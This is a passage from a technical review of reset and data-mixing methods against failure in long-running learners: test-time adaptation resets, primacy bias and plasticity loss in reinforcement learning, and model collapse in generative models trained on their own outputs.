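The choice of trigger can decide whether resets help. Lim and colleagues tested several triggers on ROID, leaving out ASR's recovery penalty and its other additions. Without resets, ROID averaged 33.9% accuracy over the three levels of CCC. Resetting when predictions became extremely confident lowered this to 31.7%, and resetting when the data differed greatly from the source data lowered it to 32.4%. RDumb's fixed schedule raised it to 34.5%, and ASR's resets raised it to 37.3%.

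Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, kept RDumb's loss but replaced its schedule with drift detection. One version tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction entropy H, and resets when the current value is unusual:

|H − μ| / σ > k

Another trigger applies the same test to the KL divergence between the current prediction and a reference based on earlier ones. On CCC-Medium, in runs of one million images, RDumb averaged 41.6% accuracy, the entropy trigger 44.2% and the KL trigger 43.8%. The entropy trigger's advantage over RDumb was 5.7 points when corruptions changed fastest and only 0.5 when they changed slowest. This makes sense because a complete change from one corruption to another takes about 34,000 images at the fastest speed and 170,000 at the slowest. RDumb resets every 64,000 images, an interval that spans nearly two changes at the fastest speed and less than half of one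 at the slowest.

RDumb++ still requires choosing a threshold parameter, k. Accuracy was 43.5% with k at 2, 44.2% at 2.5 and 42.8% at 3, and Mishra acknowledges that the best threshold may differ between datasets. The trigger also responds to a change in the predictions, whatever its cause. A sudden switch from fog to snow can set it off even if the model is still performing well, while a gradual collapse may go undetected because the running mean shifts with the predictions.

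Mishra also tried soft resets, which move every weight only part of the way back to the source. In the main comparison, they averaged 41.7%, no better than RDumb. In a separate test of different reset strengths, the best setting scored 44.3%, so the evidence is inconsistent. Soft resets differ from ASR's partial resets, which return some layers completely and leave others unchanged.

ASR's measure is also weak on small batches, which may have too few images to show whether predictions are varied. On one CCC-Easy stream, ROID with ASR scored 25.6% with four images per batch and 6.5% with two. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a trigger for models that receive one image at a time. Their method, SEGA, blanks out 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the entropy of the prediction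 changes. They expect this change to be larger when a model is near collapse. SEGA restores the source weights when the running average of the change exceeds seven times its lowest value so far.

On a vision transformer running through the 15 ImageNet corruptions, SEGA's error was 37.1%, compared with 40.8% for RDumb and 42.5% for ReservoirTTA. SEGA also uses a different training loss, so the trigger may not account for the whole difference. But removing the trigger raised SEGA's error to 49.0% on the same test, and from 10.8% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10-C. Doloriel and colleagues note that each reset discards everything learned since the last one, and suggest partial resets as a possible improvement.

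### Keeping several models instead of discarding one

In *ReservoirTTA*, Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025) addressed this loss by storing a separate set of adapted weights for each kind of condition. They argue that fog and noise, for example, may require weights too different for a single model to retain both.

For each batch, ReservoirTTA uses a separate frozen network to summarise the visual style of the images, such as their texture. It compares this summary with the centres of the styles it has already seen. If none is close enough, it creates a new model by copying whichever stored model gives the most confident and varied predictions on the batch. It then trains only the model that matches the current style, so learning about noise does not overwrite what another model has learned about fog. It makes its final predictions by averaging the weights of all the stored models, giving the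 most weight to those whose styles are closest to the batch.

Vray and colleagues compared keeping specialised models with resetting on CIFAR-100-C, repeated 20 times. On the last pass, the error was 32.2% with RDumb's fixed resets, 31.2% with resets only when the style changed, and 28.4% with the specialised models kept. Keeping what the models had learned therefore helped more than timing the resets better. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, ReservoirTTA with EATA reduced its error from 58.0% to 51.0%, while EATA alone went from 57.5% to 55.9% and RDumb from 59.8% to 56.8%.

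Each of ReservoirTTA's specialised models still learns from its own predictions. With Tent as the base, ReservoirTTA's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 38.1% to 44.0% over the 20 passes, although Tent alone reached 99.0%. In the CCC table above, ReservoirTTA was strong at the easy and medium levels, but on CCC-Hard its accuracy was only 1.2% with ETA and 13.7% with ROID, compared with 15.4% for RDumb. It works best on top of a method that already limits drift. It adds up to 30% to the computation of methods like EATA but uses little extra memory, because it stores only the trainable weights.

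### When the source is a poor place to restart

The source model limits how useful a full reset can be. After each reset, the source weights produce the first labels, and the model has only until the next reset to learn. RDumb therefore can't learn anything that takes longer than one interval, however long the stream runs. It also has to relearn a permanent change, such as a scratched lens, every 1,000 steps.

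*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a case in which resets hurt performance. On CCC-Hard with a vision transformer, ROID scored 24.0% without resets, 23.5% with RDumb and 16.0% with ASR. The frozen source model scored 13.4%. Lim and colleagues had found the opposite with the same kind of network, where ROID scored 14.3% without resets, 25.7% with RDumb and 28.1% with ASR.

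The length of the streams may explain part of this disagreement. One run in the later study lasted 3,128 batches, compared with about 117,000 in a full CCC run, so ROID had much less time to collapse and resets had less damage to undo. That could explain RDumb's small loss, but hardly the eight points that ASR lost. A weak source model alone doesn't explain ASR's loss either, since in the same study ASR improved ROID by 1.5 points on a ResNet-50 whose frozen accuracy was only 1.3%.

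*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* also tested a safeguard that blocks resets while the source model's predictions are very uncertain. Adding it to a modified version of ROID with ASR raised accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%, almost level with ROID without resets. But the safeguard would not block a reset to a source model that is confidently wrong.

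## Resetting a reinforcement-learning agent while keeping its experience

RDumb and ASR return a classifier to a pretrained model. Many reinforcement-learning agents, such as simulated robots and game players, have no pretrained model to return to, so a reset gives them new random weights. The agent keeps its record of past actions and rewards, which is separate from its weights, and after a reset it can often learn more from that record than it could before.

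### How first experiences come to dominate

The agent's experience is stored in a replay buffer. Each entry contains a situation, the action the agent took, the reward it received and the situation that followed. The agent trains on random samples from the buffer, so it can use each experience many times. Early entries get the most use. If each step draws one entry at random from all those stored so far, entry i is used about ln(T/i) times by step T. After a million steps, the 1,000th entry has been used about 6.9 times and the 500,000th about 0.7 times.

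Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents overfit their first experiences, which harms their later learning. This primacy bias can reinforce itself, because a poorly trained agent acts badly, and its actions determine what data it collects next. The risk grows with the replay ratio, the number of updates the agent makes per step of experience.

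To show the effect in an extreme form, the researchers used SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), a standard algorithm for continuous control, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent still had not recovered. Penalizing large weights did not help at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

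A second experiment used a more realistic nine updates per step, and the agent again performed poorly. A newly initialised agent given the failing agent's buffer quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

### Resetting the weights but not the buffer

Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. They tested it with three algorithms: SPR on 26 Atari games, SAC on ten control tasks, and DrQ on 19 control tasks in which the agent sees only images. Atari scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human-level play, and control scores have a maximum of 1,000. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the results.

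| | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The evidence is strongest for SPR and DrQ, since the 95% confidence intervals for SAC overlap. The plain average for Atari rose much more, from 0.58 to 0.91. However, more than half of that increase came from a single game, Up N Down. Resets made the agent worse in Pong.

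Resetting the layers to their original random values worked almost as well as drawing new ones, so unlucky starting weights were not the problem. The depth of the reset mattered more. Resetting all of SPR's layers clearly reduced its scores, probably because the early layers hold visual features that take a long time to relearn.

The benefit also depends heavily on the replay ratio, as these SAC scores show.

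| Updates per step | 1 | 9 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without resets | 500 | 459 | 301 | 149 | 39 |
| With resets | 401 | 628 | 651 | 584 | 520 |

Resets lowered the score by a fifth at one update per step, probably in part because the agent recovered slowly. If a reset agent needs 20,000 updates to become competent again, it acts badly for 20,000 steps at one update per step, but for only 625 steps at 32 updates per step. Resets let the agent learn more from each experience, but this takes more computation. SAC's best result used nine updates per step with resets and one without them.

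### Why the agent recovers

Nikishin and colleagues found that agents often regained their earlier performance within a few thousand steps of a reset. When they also emptied DrQ's replay buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. The rewards in the buffer are fresh ground truth because they came from the environment, and resetting the weights does not change them.

The agent's training signal is only partly ground truth, however. Agents of this kind learn a value Q for each action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow it. The target for each update is:

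target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the observed reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 100. If the network's estimate has risen to 1,000, the target is 1 + 990 = 991, which retains 99% of the error. Nikishin and colleagues saw values stay inflated even after hundreds of thousands of updates. In another failed run, the agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts, but its value network had settled on its own faulty estimates and made no progress. Resetting the network discards these estimates while keeping the rewards the agent has already observed.

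The same reset would not help a learner that stored its own guesses as labels. Suppose a classifier has labelled and saved 1,000 foggy photographs, mistaking 300 buses for trucks. A new network trained on those labels would learn the same mistake, and nothing in the stored data would correct it. A buffer of scores from a faulty reward model would also preserve that model's mistakes.

Even true rewards cover only the actions the agent tried. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) found resets ineffective on MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks that require extensive exploration. They argue that a reset agent can no longer exploit what it has learned, which upsets the balance between exploring and using known good actions.

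### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is the declining ability of a long-trained network to learn anything new. It can happen even when every label is correct and the learner has no influence over its data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two classes of ImageNet photographs apart. The labels were correct and the tasks did not get harder. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse. This decline was not forgetting, because the network was tested on each new task rather than on old ones.

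The primacy bias is narrower than loss of plasticity, since it concerns the lasting effect of an agent's first experiences. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that loss of plasticity could explain the primacy bias. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says research has shifted from early overfitting to measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding, weights that keep growing, and internal features that become too similar.

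Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from newly collected data, without a replay buffer. The ant's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, even though the task never changed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode, and most of the network's units had become inactive.

### Continual backpropagation

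Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units at a time. After each ordinary update, it revises a usefulness score u for every unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ_k |w_k|

Here h is the unit's output and w_k are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores low if its output or its outgoing weights are close to zero. The method gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not affect the network's predictions at first. The zero outgoing weights also give the new unit a score of zero, so the method protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

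That experiment added classes of images five at a time until there were 100. By the end, a network trained the ordinary way was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all the classes, but continual backpropagation eliminated this gap. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps. Continual backpropagation leaves most of the network in place, so unlike a full reset, it doesn't need a replay buffer to recover.

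Continual backpropagation can still fail in longer runs. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a similar ant for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. Continual backpropagation and the other methods that fully replace units all had runs in which performance collapsed. McCutcheon and colleagues attribute the collapses to sudden changes in weights. Their own method moves each unit only part of the way back toward random weights, and moves less useful units further. None of its 15 runs collapsed. On a sequence of simplified Atari games, its final score was 52.3, compared with 5.8 for continual backpropagation, but each method had only five runs and the results varied widely.

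### Unsafe behaviour during recovery

A temporary loss of skill after a reset matters little in a simulator but could be dangerous in a car. Kim and colleagues therefore train several agents and reset them one at a time. Their method chooses among the agents' proposed actions using value estimates from the agent that has gone longest without a reset, which makes a newly reset agent less likely to take control. In tests with explicit safety limits, this led to fewer violations during training than ordinary resets did.

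*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) goes further by preventing a newly reset network from acting. One network acts while a second trains on the same experience. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the acting network and puts the other in control. The table gives scores on four control tasks, averaged over all of training, so they include any losses after resets.

| | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
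|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| Ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

Ordinary resets helped on average even at one update per step, where Nikishin and colleagues had found that they hurt performance. The effect varied by task. Resets raised the four-legged robot's score from 377 to 568 but lowered the two-legged "cheetah" robot's score from 616 to 530.

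Maheshwari and colleagues also confirmed that stored experience matters. Cutting AltNet's buffer from one million entries to 400,000 lowered its scores. With PPO, which has no buffer, ordinary resets made performance collapse, while AltNet scored nearly twice as high as PPO alone. AltNet's second network could learn from the first one's new experience before taking over.

### Whether gentler methods now match resets

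A better network design can make resets unnecessary on standard control tasks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built SimbaV2, which keeps its internal signals at a fixed length and rescales its weights to a fixed length after every update. Across 57 tasks, SimbaV2 without resets scored 0.892 with two updates per step and 0.911 with eight. BRO, an earlier method with resets, scored 0.807 with ten. Adding resets to SimbaV2 slightly lowered its performance, although they helped its predecessor, Simba, at high replay ratios. This is good evidence that resets were compensating for a fault that better design can prevent.

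Resets may help more when observations are noisy. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three tasks with random errors in their sensor readings. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and across all three their relative advantage grew with the noise. They also worked better alone than with layer normalisation, which controls a network's internal signals less strictly than SimbaV2's constraints, which the study did not test. In the hardest settings, runaway value estimates did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity.

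Another approach is to change which experiences the agent learns from. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) describes sampling older experiences less often and surprising ones more often. This may not replace resets, since SPR already favoured surprising experiences and still benefited from resets.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, instead make the reset itself gentler. For each weight matrix W, they find the closest matrix W̃ that satisfies:

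W̃ᵀW̃ = I

This condition makes the columns of the matrix perpendicular and equal in length, which restores some properties of a fresh network while changing the old weights as little as possible. FIRE beat a full reset on one of three Atari games and was competitive on the other two. In image classification, FIRE caused little or no drop in accuracy, while full resets caused a sharp drop.

Han and colleagues also tested a small language model that continued its pretraining on a larger collection of text. Fully resetting the model gave worse results than not resetting it, even though the training data still included the earlier text. Keeping the ground truth is therefore not enough if the model takes too long to relearn from it.

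Larger language models may also have a primacy bias. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on mixed problems mostly improved performance on those the pretrained model already handled well. Training on hard problems expanded what the model could solve, but too much of it made the model forget easier ones. Resetting the model to random weights would remove this bias, but also everything the model had learned in pretraining. Storing experience can help without a reset. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replaying a language model's earlier successful attempts reduced forgetting more effectively than restricting how far the model could change.

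## Keeping human data in the training set of generative models

A reset agent can relearn from its replay buffer because the rewards stored there came from the environment. Human text and photographs can serve the same purpose for a generative model, which learns to produce new examples like those in its training data. Generative model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when such models train repeatedly on generated data. Usually, each model generates a dataset to train the next, which often starts from new random weights. Errors therefore pass between models mainly through the data, and most remedies change what goes into the dataset.

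### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest generative model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples, and fit a new Gaussian to them. Then draw 100 samples from the new curve, fit again, and so on. The fit measures the spread around the samples' own average, and samples lie slightly closer to that average than to the true mean. The usual maximum-likelihood fit therefore underestimates the variance by one part in 100 on average:

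expected v_{t+1} = (1 − 1/100) × v_t

The expected variance falls by 1% per generation, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 samples come from the original distribution in every generation. Ignoring any drift of the mean, the variance follows:

v_{t+1} = 0.99 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v_t)

The variance settles at 0.099/0.109, or about 91% of its original value. Each fit still loses 1% of the variance, but the original samples restore some of it. By the same formula, a 1% share of original data would hold the variance at about 50%, and a 50% share would hold it at 98%. Drift of the mean adds a little variance, which would raise the 91% to about 95%.

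Dividing by 99 instead of 100, a standard correction, removes the 1% loss on average but does not prevent collapse. Most runs still lose variance. After 100 generations the median variance is about 36% of its starting value, while a few runs with very wide curves keep the average at 1. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the corrected variance eventually reaches zero with probability 1, and that the average squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growing distance comes from the mean drifting, not from the loss of variance. In the example, the mean's average squared distance from its starting point grows by 0.01 per generation.

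The two results can look contradictory because one describes nearly every run and the other describes an average over all runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single runs, since developers train only one sequence of large models and never see the average of many.

In richer data, rare examples disappear first. If a fact appears in one document out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents misses it about 37% of the time. A model trained on a sample that misses it cannot learn the fact or pass it on, much as a collapsed classifier cannot recover a class it no longer predicts. Shumailov et al. call the loss of rare examples early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

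### Language models that train on their own continuations

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then gave the model every 64-token passage of the training text and had it write the next 64 tokens. These continuations became the training set for the next generation.

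When later generations trained on no original text, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. In an earlier version of the study, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose, fell slightly and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

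The comparison supports keeping human text but does not isolate the effect of doing so, because the models trained with original text also trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of five. Every generation also started from a model already trained on the real articles, so the weights retained some human information even when the dataset contained no human text.

Average perplexity also fails to capture some of the damage. Given a passage about church towers, the first model continued with more text about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

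### Three loops for image models

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compares three training loops that differ in how they use real images. In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trains only on generated images. In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model also trains on the same fixed set of real images. In the fresh data loop, each model trains on new real images along with generated ones.

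The fully synthetic loop failed quickly. A face generator amplified a faint cross-hatched pattern with each generation, and the quality and variety of its faces fell. Handwritten digits from another model were illegible by the tenth generation.

Developers usually select for good-looking output, and Alemohammad and colleagues found that this changes how the model fails. When they biased sampling toward typical images, the digits stayed legible, but variety disappeared faster, until the model produced little more than one version of each digit. In the Gaussian example, a bias that multiplies the variance by 0.8 at each step leaves 11% of the original variance after ten generations, however many samples the fit uses.

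Keeping the original faces slowed the decline, and the researchers concluded that fixed real data only delays it. Schaeffer et al. drew the opposite conclusion from the same graph. They say the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, so the result shows a lasting loss but not endless deterioration. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) cites work by Bertrand and colleagues, who also found that loops with fixed real data need not collapse if the share of generated data is low enough.

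Only the fresh data loop avoided a progressive decline. In one test, Alemohammad and colleagues started one series of Gaussian models from 100 real samples and another from 1,000, then gave every later generation 100 fresh real samples and 900 generated ones. Both series settled at the same distance from the true distribution, so the size of the original dataset had no lasting effect. A developer who discards a large original dataset and relies on a small fresh supply can therefore still end up with a worse model than the first one.

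Generated data can be useful in this loop because it carries information from earlier fresh samples. Suppose a share p of each training set is fresh and the model samples without bias. A short calculation shows that the loop's estimate of the Gaussian's mean becomes as accurate as a fit to (2 − p) times as many fresh samples. With 100 fresh and 900 generated samples, it matches a fit to 190 fresh ones. With biased sampling, however, Alemohammad and colleagues found that adding too much generated data gives worse results than using the fresh data alone. The ratio of generated to real data at which this happened fell as the supply of real data grew.

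### Replacing data or accumulating it

Many early experiments deleted each generation's data before training the next model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping all the data, so that generation 10 trains on the original data and nine generated datasets of equal size.

They prove the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number y from d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain noise with variance σ². Each later model learns from answers that the previous model generated, with new noise added. If new data replace the old, the expected error after n generations is:

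error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulate, it is:

error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Its terms are 1/i² because the data from generation i make up a fraction 1/i of the training set when they arrive. Their noise moves the fitted model 1/i as much as it would alone, and this movement is squared. When each generation's data replace the previous data, the noise has its full effect and adds to all the noise before it.

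The accumulated training set is also larger, which could be the real reason for its advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider a third case, in which each generation's training set is as large as the accumulated one but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replaced, fixed size | Replaced, growing size | Accumulated |
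|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Keeping the old data stops the growth of the error, while adding more generated data only slows it. By the hundredth generation, the original examples make up only 1% of the accumulated set, but this is still enough because each new dataset has less influence than the last. The limit of 1.64 is roughly the error of a model fitted to 61% of the original examples.

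Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on short children's stories. Test loss rose when they replaced the stories with generated ones, and stayed level or fell when they added the generated stories to the existing ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original dataset, not of human writing in particular. A model of molecular shapes also remained stable for eight generations when its training data accumulated.

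Accumulating data worked less well for an image model trained on celebrity faces. The model's error rose much more slowly than when data was replaced, but it kept rising, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The bound for linear regression therefore does not hold for every network.

Accumulation also requires more and more compute, because the hundredth generation trains on 100 times as much data as the first. Training each generation on a fixed-size sample of everything collected so far avoids this growth. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose that sample.

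Shi and colleagues first looked for a faster cause of decline than shrinking variance. With 32,768 training images, the Gaussian calculation predicts that only 0.003% of the variance is lost per generation, yet real image models deteriorate within a few generations. They found that their models gradually stopped creating new images and began copying the training set. Generated images formed tight clusters, so a dataset of the same size contained less variety and the next model could memorise it more easily. Choosing more widely spread images from the pool of real and generated ones slowed the shift towards copying and improved image quality.

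### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the case for accumulation. It reports that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that adding real data does not prevent it unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero.

Their main result also concerns linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. A share p of the n examples comes from a synthetic source that gives systematically different answers, and c² is the average squared difference from the right ones. When n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error is approximately:

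error = σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term falls as the dataset size n grows, but the second does not depend on n, so the error eventually stops falling. Giving synthetic examples a lower fixed weight reduces this error floor but does not remove it.

The floor can be very low, however. With 100 inputs and σ² and c² both equal to 1, a 10% synthetic share adds 0.01 to the error, which equals the noise term at 10,000 examples. A 1% share adds 0.0001, which the noise term doesn't fall to until the dataset reaches a million examples. The 1% result therefore describes what happens as data grow without limit, and is little guide to how much harm a developer would notice.

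Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted plateau in small networks that classify handwritten digits. In language models trained on simple stories, generated text slowed improvement, but they did not observe the plateau they expected. Their theory also predicts that poor synthetic data often harms larger models more, though the trend can reverse when the model is large compared with the dataset.

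Gerstgrasser et al. and Dohmatob et al. disagree partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser et al. say a model collapses if its error grows without limit over the generations, so an error floor of p²c² is not collapse, because it never rises. Dohmatob et al. say a model collapses when more data stop reducing its error. Accumulation does lead to collapse in this sense, because the error approaches 1.64 times the first model's and no amount of further generated data reduces it.

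The two results also rest on different assumptions about the generator. Dohmatob and colleagues keep its mismatch c² fixed while the dataset grows. In the accumulation formula, the generator learns from the T original examples, so a larger T makes every later generation more accurate. If c² shrank in the same way, the floor in the strong-collapse formula would shrink too. The pessimistic result therefore fits a flawed outside source that never improves, such as text from an old model that remains on the web. The optimistic result fits a series of models that keeps its first dataset and passes on only random errors.

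Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the most catastrophic scenarios are unlikely because developers of the largest models already accumulate data and improve its quality, but they consider the loss of rare examples a real threat. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so their assessment of it is not independent.

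Two other standards are more demanding. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes preventing a decline from mitigating it, where performance levels off below that of the first generation. Accumulation in the regression example only mitigates the decline.

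### How much human data, and with what weight

Recent theory gives no single safe share of human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calls small, fixed proportions insufficient and concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. The share needed depends on the goal. In the Gaussian example, one per cent of original data keeps the variance from reaching zero, but half of the variance is still lost.

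More generated samples do not always make up for a shortage of real ones. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses image generators that receive a fixed proportion of fresh data in each generation. It separates four sources of error and shows that one of them, truncation of the diffusion process, is enough to make the models drift away from the real data. A larger sample cannot correct this error because it comes from the procedure itself.

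Developers can also give real examples more weight than generated ones. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, cite two recent studies that optimise this weight. The Gaussian mean again provides a simple case. Suppose each generation has equal numbers of fresh and generated samples, and the fresh ones receive a total weight w. The long-run error, relative to using the fresh samples alone, is:

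(w² + (1 − w)²) / (1 − (1 − w)²)

This is 0.67 with equal weights, reaches its minimum of 0.62 when w is about 0.62, and would be 1 if the generated half were ignored. The best policy in this case is therefore to weight the fresh data moderately more than the generated data. The generated samples are worth giving lasting weight because the generator here, unlike the synthetic source in the strong-collapse result, has no systematic error of its own.

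Accumulating generated data adds no new information, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulation alone cannot improve performance from one generation to the next.

When developers cannot tell which examples come from humans, they can change the loss instead. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) observed in *FORTIFAI* that a language model assigns unusually high probabilities to text it generated itself. Their loss ignores any token whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, so the model learns mostly from text that is harder to predict.

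Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested this loss in a demanding version of the loop. At each of six stages, the current model rewrote the whole dataset, and the researchers added one new portion of human text. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and about 15%. They report that models trained with the new loss could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The loss delays collapse but adds no information, and its threshold needs careful tuning. In their Gaussian simulation, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the decline in variance, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

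### Filtering generated data through an outside verifier

Developers rarely train on everything a model generates. They often keep only the outputs that a verifier accepts, which may be a program, a person or another model. The verifier's decisions are a form of fresh ground truth if they rely on information from outside the training loop, though they may be wrong.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated training with an imperfect verifier. A model generates answers, the verifier filters them, and the model retrains on those that remain. The verifier accepts any answer close enough to its own estimate of the right answer, but never reveals that estimate.

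A verifier can improve a model just by accepting or rejecting its answers. Suppose the right answer is 0 and the verifier's estimate is also 0. The model's answers average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts everything between −1 and 1. About 48% of the answers pass, and they average 0.28, so a model retrained on them starts the next round much closer to the right answer.

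The next table shows the same calculation for verifiers with different estimates, assuming unlimited samples and the same spread of answers in every round. Each figure is the model's average answer, so closer to 0 is better.

| Verifier's estimate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
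| −0.3 | 1.00 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.5 |

In every case the model approaches the verifier's estimate, whatever the true value is. A slightly biased verifier can bring a large early improvement, but further rounds may undo part of it, as in the third row. A verifier less accurate than the original model makes the model worse from the start.

Yi and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression. If θ_k is the model after k rounds and θ_c is the verifier's estimate, then:

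E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^{2k} E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

Here ρ is a number below 1, so the influence of the starting model shrinks by a constant factor in each round. The noise term disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change what the model converges to. Without a verifier, ρ would be 1, and larger samples could at best keep the model unchanged.

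Whether the first round helps depends on a trade-off between variance and bias. The original model has random errors because it learned from limited real data. Filtering removes answers that reflect the largest of these errors, which lowers the variance, but it also adds the verifier's bias. Training improves the model if filtering reduces variance by more than it adds bias and enough samples pass the filter. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited samples cannot remove all the error in one round, as the 0.28 in the first row of the table illustrates.

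Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image model that started with only 500 real handwritten digits. A verifier scored the model's output for realism, and they kept the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Training on unfiltered output made the images much worse.

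The strongest verifier had itself trained on all 60,000 real images, so their information reached the model through the filter. The result therefore doesn't show that 500 real images are nearly as good as 60,000. When the verifiers had seen fewer real images, progress stopped earlier or reversed. The researchers also note that their verifier reduced variety because it more often rejected digits that were harder to generate. Filtering for quality can thus have the same drawback as the biased sampling in the experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues.

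In a second test, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5% that best matched human summaries. Performance improved for several rounds and then stabilised. Training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear improvement, but it caused no collapse over 15 rounds.

### Why a stricter filter can do worse

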